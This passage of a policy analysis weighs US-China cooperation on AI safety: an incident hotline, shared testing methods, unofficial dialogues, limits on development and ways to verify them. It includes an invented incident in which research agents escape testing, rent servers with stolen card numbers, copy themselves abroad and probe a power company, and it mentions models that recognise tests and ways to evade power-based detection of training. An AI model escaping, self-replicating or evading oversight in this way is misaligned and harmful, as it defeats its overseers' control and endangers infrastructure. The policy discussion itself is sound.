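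China has also been harder to reach in a crisis than the Soviet Union was. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Some Chinese strategists compare crisis lines to seat belts that encourage a speeding driver, because they think the lines make American military patrols near China seem safer. An official who reasons this way could think the AI channel lets American laboratories race with less fear. But Beijing has agreed to set up the channel, so that view has not prevailed.

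### Are the talks worth holding?

American sceptics fear that talks give China cover to catch up. Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, complained in 2023 of "zombie engagement", in which officials put off defensive measures to secure meetings with Beijing. Trump's explanation for Lutnick's possible delay fits that complaint. If diplomacy delayed the November rule, Chinese companies had longer to rent American chips.

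That harm comes from Washington's concessions to keep the talks going, and the administration could avoid it by refusing to bargain with export controls. The talks themselves don't slow American developers, since neither government has promised to limit AI development. A joint pause would slow them, and China could use it to catch up if it cheated.

Others doubt that talks will achieve much. Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks an alert system is easy to achieve but questions whether the two sides will use it effectively. He points out that the system leaves out private companies, and he expects little change in the competition between the two countries.

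Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, replies that American officials can learn from talks where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed. She calls this "self-preservation" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The information could be valuable because Chinese companies publish little about their tests for loss of control. American officials could ask whether the regulator requires any such tests before a company releases a model's weights.

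But Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities in order to exploit them. Chinese officials who read that would have good reason to say as little as possible. They might also suspect that Washington was asking about safety to learn how strong Chinese models are. American officials have a similar worry, since a detailed account of how OpenAI tests its agents could help a Chinese laboratory improve its own. Both sides would find it easier to start by sharing facts that help prevent accidents but reveal little about how to build a better model, such as the kinds of failure they have seen and whom to contact in an emergency.

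## What could the two countries do next, and could each check the other?

The easiest next steps need no trust, because each government would take them for its own reasons. Setting up a working channel for communicating about AI incidents and agreeing on shared testing methods would be harder. The hardest step would be a joint limit on how far AI may advance, which would be dangerous for either country to accept unless it could catch the other cheating.

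### Separate action at home

Sheehan calls the least demanding option "AI safety in parallel". Each government makes its own country's AI safer because it thinks this serves its own security, whatever the other does, and neither takes on any obligation to the other. For example, Washington might require companies to test powerful models for loss of control before using them internally, and Beijing might make its recommended circuit breakers compulsory.

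The two sides would still exchange information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities. Sheehan thinks each can learn from the other. Frontier safety research is more established in the United States, while China has spent four years registering and testing models and revising its rules as the technology changed.

Capability gains are the main thing that exchanges on safety could leak, since a method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary. Nobody can measure the trade-off that precisely, but officials could ask whether the safety gain from each proposed exchange outweighs the gain in capability.

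He wants the talks to make each side more confident that the other understands the risks, which is easier to judge than the other's intentions. If a Chinese official says that a laboratory tests for deception, an American engineer can ask how it deals with models that recognise when they are being tested. The answer will probably show whether anyone has run such tests, but it won't show whether the laboratory would delay a release because of the results.

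Sheehan would walk away if China offered safety measures only in exchange for chips, because he doubts that a half-hearted concession would make AI any safer. He also accepts that parallel action may not be enough. Parallel action would help most if both governments already wanted to be careful and distrust was the only obstacle. It would do little to reassure a government that feared falling behind, because its rival could speed up again at any time.

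### A working incident channel

In the September agreement, the two countries promised a channel but did not specify how it would work. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces secrecy and misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what they build. It requires only enough trust for each side to take a warning seriously.

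The most useful public design is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The paper defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and attacks that are clearly the work of a government.

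This definition would keep trivial matters off the line, but it might also exclude the July attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody. To cover such cases, a second trigger would require a government to send a warning whenever an AI system, without human instructions, broke into computers that its developer does not run or copied itself onto them. If the developer had stopped every known copy, a written notice within a week would be enough. Otherwise, the government would call within an hour of finding out.

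Both triggers concern what a system did, which matters because agreements that depend on judging motives have worked badly. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent" of helping their companies. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Under the second trigger, the caller would have to say that nobody ordered the attack, but would have to call whether or not the other side believed it.

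#### Who calls whom

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already deals with the leading developers. China's foreign ministry would run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes disrupt military contacts more easily than civilian ones.

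The record supports them. The existing defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call, and Beijing refused a call on it after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. But the link has worked. In 2020, according to War on the Rocks, General Mark Milley used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump was not going to manufacture a crisis before the election.

Neither government has an obvious agency to lead this work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some role in frontier AI and finds that none clearly controls model evaluation, release decisions or diplomacy on the subject. It sees a similar problem in China. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), sees much the same gap and wants both governments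 to name the responsible departments and specify which incidents require notice.

#### What the caller must say

The first message should be short and, like those on the 1963 hotline, written. It would contain:

- when the incident began and whether it is still going on
- what the system is doing, and the addresses of the computers it is using
- what the caller has done to stop it
- what the caller wants the other side to do, or to avoid doing
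- the name of an engineer who can answer questions, and the time of the next message

The caller would leave out the model's weights, how the company trained it, and the details of any unfixed software flaw. The details of the flaw are the most likely to leak. A government that learns exactly how an agent broke into a cloud service could use the same method.

#### An invented incident

Suppose that an American company is testing 400 research agents one winter night. The times below are Washington's, 13 hours behind Beijing's.

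1. At 2.10 a.m. an engineer notices that some agents have left the test environment, rented servers with stolen card numbers and copied themselves to Frankfurt, Singapore and Shanghai. Nobody told them to.
2. At 2.40 the company has stopped the test but cannot reach the copies. It calls CAISI's duty officer.
3. At 3.20 CAISI confirms that the incident meets the second trigger. The State Department sends Beijing the first message, which lists 11 servers in Shanghai and asks China to disconnect them without erasing them.
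4. At 3.35 the foreign ministry acknowledges the message and passes it to the Cyberspace Administration, which orders the cloud provider to cut off the servers and preserve their records.
5. At 5.00 Beijing reports two more servers that were not on the list. One had been probing the network of a power company. The American engineer supplies a pattern of traffic that identifies the agents, and China uses it to search for others.
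6. At 9.00 both sides report no new activity. They agree to exchange messages twice a day for a week, since neither can prove that it has found every copy.
7. A month later, technical officials meet to compare what happened with what each side knew at the time.

The call is most useful between the third and fifth steps. Without it, China's security services would have discovered an American AI system probing their electricity supply and had to guess why. Beijing can also check the list of servers. If the records show that the agents rented servers and copied themselves as described, the claim of an accident becomes more believable. A government could still disguise an attack as an escape, but it would have to give up the servers it was using.

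The second step is the weakest. Federal law does not generally require the company to call CAISI. Unless lives are in imminent danger, California gives the company 15 days to report, which would be far too late. The administration could make prompt reporting a condition of its testing agreements with developers. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped, but think waiting for them to mature would take too long.

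The final step is a standing body that Godek and Elmgren propose in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea. The body would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents. They find that such dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get some practical or strategic value.

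Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends "selective sharing" in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), beginning with limited information about incidents, including what is already public. The two governments could start with a rehearsal in which officials work through the Hugging Face attack as if it had just begun and find out where their procedure for sharing information fails.

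The two countries might also have to agree on what to do when neither is responsible for a dangerous AI system. In June 2024 an article in Lawfare described a hypothetical case in which China learns that an advanced system in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. A communication channel limited to each side's own models would not cover such a case.

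### Shared testing methods

Testing requires more trust, because a good test can contain knowledge that helps someone build a better or more dangerous model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of research for four dangers: cooperation might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

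| Area | Example | Main concern | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a training run used | Inspectors could learn about hardware and its weaknesses | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments could bend standards to their own interests | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared research cluster | Users could turn it to other purposes or tamper with it | Harder |
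| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | Methods could improve a rival's models or expose secrets | Harder |

One of their examples shows how an evaluation can reveal ways to make models more capable. Testers often try to get the best possible performance out of a model, because underestimating its abilities could make it seem safer than it is. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. This began as a good way to test models, but developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models to improve them.

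Bucknall and colleagues assessed risks and did not compare benefits, so their ranking is not a list of priorities. Both governments urgently need better tests for loss of control, but these tests fall in one of the harder areas for cooperation. Within that area, the distinction between how to organise a test and what to put in it may be more useful than the overall verdict. Bucknall and colleagues think it is safer to cooperate on evaluating the systems that monitor and control a model than on evaluating the model directly.

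Singer would similarly let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams (the people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave), but not share the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge they feed into their models. On loss of control, Sheehan suggested at the Brookings event reported by China Daily that the two countries discuss how to test a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and how to build a sandbox it cannot escape. A better sandbox does little to help a rival make its agents more capable, though it might let the rival experiment with more confidence.

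The Cold War offers a precedent for helping a rival handle a dangerous technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from methods that improve the product. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both better behaved and more useful.

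That weakens one proposal in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. The centre wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and control, arguing that such techniques give nobody a lasting competitive advantage. The example of reinforcement learning from human feedback suggests that some of them do have commercial value. The centre's better argument is that American publication could make Chinese open-weight models safer even if China published nothing in return, which would also benefit Americans who use those models.

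Whether any of this works may depend on who attends the talks. According to Singer, the 2024 talks disappointed partly because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted to discuss export controls. Before the next meeting, the two governments could exchange an agenda and the names of the engineers each side will send. This would take little effort and would quickly show whether they expected the same kind of meeting.

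### What unofficial talks have produced

Scientists and former officials have already discussed much of this. Kimmel reports that Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, counts 12 unofficial "Track 2" dialogues on AI between China and the West. The Brookings–Tsinghua series has had a practical result in its glossaries.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have gone furthest on loss of control. They began in England in October 2023 and bring together leading Western and Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In a statement from Beijing in March 2024, the participants warned that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", as quoted in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). They also proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without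 explicit human approval. At a later meeting in Venice, they identified verification research as something the two sides could do together.

These statements show that prominent Chinese scientists had accepted the danger more than two years before *Qiushi* published its warning. But the statements are not binding, and Zhipu and OpenAI have continued their work on self-improving AI. It is also hard to tell how much the meetings changed anyone's mind, because scientists who already worry about AI are more likely to attend.

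American visitors have also taken practical methods to China. In April 2026, Kelly and colleagues presented a system of "indications and warning" in Shanghai and Beijing. Intelligence agencies use such systems to decide in advance which combinations of small signs would mean an attack was coming. For AI, the signs might include agents sharing information through unapproved channels. The two governments could compare lists of signs without revealing which of their own models had shown them.

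Kimmel, a former American diplomat, found some evidence that people in unofficial ("Track 2") talks expect too much of official ones. He asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in Track 2 or AI safety work to rate 12 possible topics for value and feasibility. The Track 2 group thought progress more feasible on nearly every topic. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Across both groups, the topics with the best combination of value and feasibility mostly concerned weapons and non-state actors.

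The poll covers 13 people whom Kimmel knew or found through referrals, so the exact ratings mean little. But the difference between the groups is plausible, since the former officials had watched China suspend talks over Taiwan. It also suggests that a first working group would find misuse easier to discuss than loss of control. If the governments start with misuse, they should at least agree on a date to take up loss of control, or they may never get to it.

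### Limits on development

Any promise to slow AI development needs much more trust, and the Center for American Progress proposed only that the two countries start discussing one. It wanted the September talks to define a "genuine security threat" that would lead both countries to pace AI development, and to create a working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations. It also proposed the communications channel and a presidential statement on loss of control.

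The phrase "genuine security threat" came from China. In a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions for the talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked the United States to distinguish such threats from mere technological competition. It also said that Washington must first show that its rules bind American companies. The centre considers the second condition mostly met, citing, among other things, an Illinois law that requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Beijing might reasonably reply that one state's future audits do not show what Washington will enforce now.

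The two governments could agree to suspend training of any model that meets a narrow definition, such as having escaped a sealed test and then hidden this from its testers. They would need to share little more than the definition and the fact that a model had met it. But a company that expected to lose months of work would have a strong reason not to look closely, so someone outside the company would have to run the test.

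The September summit produced a channel and a dialogue, but no definition of a threat and no joint commitment on pacing. On 8 September Bessent had dismissed a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President Vance's response to a question about pausing dangerous development. He said he did not know, because China might carry on. Both men cited China's behaviour as the obstacle, so a credible way to check it would remove their stated objection, though perhaps not the administration's general dislike of limits.

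The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which has warned about superintelligence for decades, has proposed a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe applications. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

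A ban on research would expose much more about a company than a limit on training would. To enforce the limit, inspectors need to know how much computing the company used, but to enforce the ban they need to know what its scientists are working on, which could reveal its most valuable ideas. The ban would also be harder to enforce because a few people can improve an algorithm on ordinary computers.

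Opponents object to the principle of limits as well as the details. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that if Washington limits its companies, other nations will use the opportunity to catch up, and notes that the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which had no inspections, and secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme. This is a strong argument against unverified limits, but a much weaker one against verified limits.

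Kimmel doubts that China would accept the openness that arms control needs. He compares China's position in AI to its pursuit of nuclear parity, where it prefers to build up its forces before negotiating. When asked at the Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, answered, "The short answer is no." He cited different perceptions of the risk and a lack of data.

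### How verification could work

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an inspector would have to check whether a country has truthfully described the work in its known data centres and whether it has undeclared ones. The inspector would need more than one method to check both.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
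| Chip counts | Who bought chips and, with a registry, where they are | Smuggled or undeclared chips, and what any chip is doing | Partly; there is no shared registry |
| Satellite images | Large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment | Smaller sites, and the work done inside | Yes |
| Power measurement | Patterns typical of AI training | Disguised training, and the purpose of the work | For rough estimates; otherwise in research |
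| Network monitors | Data moving between chips or out of the building | Anything that bypasses the monitor | As designs |
| On-chip records | The amount of computing, and possibly the code that ran | Older chips, and chips that someone has altered | Some components; no treaty-ready system |
| Inspections | Equipment and work that contradict a declaration | Sites the inspectors don't know about | For nuclear material; not under an AI treaty |
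| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and false declarations | Projects run by a few loyal people | Ready to set up within a year |

#### Finding the chips

Counting new chips is the most promising first step because few companies make the essential parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. They would need to count Chinese-made chips in Chinese factories, so Washington could not count all new chips just by controlling foreign suppliers.

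Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent. Epoch was looking for large sites and relied on public sources, so an intelligence agency would do better. Even so, at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner.

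Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts. They may miss smaller ones, which is worrying because 10 megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that, so 10,000 of them would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days. That is more than three times the threshold at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

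A determined government could also build data centers in unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images would reveal a cluster on the seabed, which nobody had seriously investigated before. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of a treaty do, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check.

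#### Finding out what the chips are doing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, reports that software can recognise AI training in a cooperative cloud data centre with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari found no systematic test against people trying to evade detection.

A later study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), shows that evasion could make power readings unreliable. It applied three rules for detecting training to modelled five-minute power traces. Five of the loads were not training, including a decoy that copied training's alternation between computing and communication. Every rule classed all five as training at least 97 per cent of the time. Two of the rules detected a less synchronised form of real training only 59 and 47 per cent of the time. An inspector relying on power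 alone could therefore report training where there was none and miss training that was taking place.

Measurements closer to the chip might work better. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the electric current feeding an H200 chip, including when the chip was supposedly serving customers but was actually training a model. The study used only one chip, so it doesn't show whether the method would work in a data centre with 100,000.

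On-chip records could be more exact. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and memory use, but they were designed to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat. Purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, they would be common between mid-2032 and the start of 2035, roughly four to seven years after OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

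Each country would also have to trust records produced by the other country's chips. Devices outside the chip, which engineers from both countries could examine, avoid part of this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could then ask the operator to account for what passed through it.

One way to check a company's declaration about a training run is to repeat part of the run. The company saves its progress at intervals. Inspectors choose an interval at random, repeat that stretch on a small cluster that both sides have secured, and compare the results. A mismatch suggests a false declaration. The company has to put its data and model on that cluster, which makes the cluster an attractive target for spies.

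Ansari argues that such systems should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of trying to make it impossible. A broken seal does not show what happened, but it gives the other country a reason to ask and perhaps to suspend its own obligations.

#### Asking people

A large secret AI project needs many engineers, any of whom might reveal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. The programmes would offer whistleblowers asylum and reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance, and staff interviews would take place in neutral locations. If interviewers ask only about compliance, interviews expose less sensitive information than an inspection, though a frightened or boastful engineer may say more.

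The method would probably work less well in China, where whistleblowers would take a greater personal risk. It also misses projects that a few loyal people can run with AI agents, and automated research will make such projects easier.

Baker and colleagues conclude that these human methods could give some assurance with little preparation, but that a cheating country could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Governments could therefore check a limit on very large training runs fairly well, but they could hardly check a ban on research.

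The two countries could begin that research together before agreeing on any limit. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to test their methods. Bucknall and colleagues cite this exercise as a model. An AI version could use a few hundred older chips in Singapore. One team would try to hide a training run and the other would try to find it, and then they would swap roles. Neither country would have to expose its best chips or models, although each would learn some of the other's techniques.

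### Large training runs and scattered chips

Verification is easiest when a country trains very large models in a few very large data centres, as Americans are supposedly doing. China's supposed approach is harder to check. If state companies and agencies spread 100,000 chips over a thousand small sites, none would be large enough for a satellite to pick out.

Chips scattered like this are poorly suited to training one giant model, because training requires them to exchange data constantly over fast connections. They are much better for running research agents, which can work on separate problems and exchange only the results. A hospital's servers could analyse scans by day and test ideas for a new training method at night. A laboratory in the United States can likewise move chips from serving customers to AI research without altering the building. If recursive self-improvement depends more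 on such research than on single huge training runs, counting large data centres will miss much of the relevant research.

A strict treaty would therefore disrupt AI Plus despite promising to preserve existing applications. The system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient requires every chip covered by the agreement to be in a monitored facility. A steelworks with its own AI servers might have to move that work to an approved data centre, perhaps with foreign inspectors in it. Baker and colleagues set a more practical scope, the use of thousands of chips for several months. That would not affect most factories, but it would miss a research effort spread among them.

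Open weights create a different problem, because a limit on future training does not take back models that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can adapt it using far less computing power than the original training took, probably too little for any of these methods to detect. A country could keep its promise while thousands of people elsewhere improved a model it had released the year before.

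But openness also makes promises about safety testing unusually easy to check. If Beijing agreed that its companies would test models for deception and self-replication before publishing the weights, American testers could download each new model and repeat the tests without going to China. China could not do the same with a model that Anthropic kept for its own staff. However, by the time the Americans found a dangerous model, anyone else could have downloaded it too.
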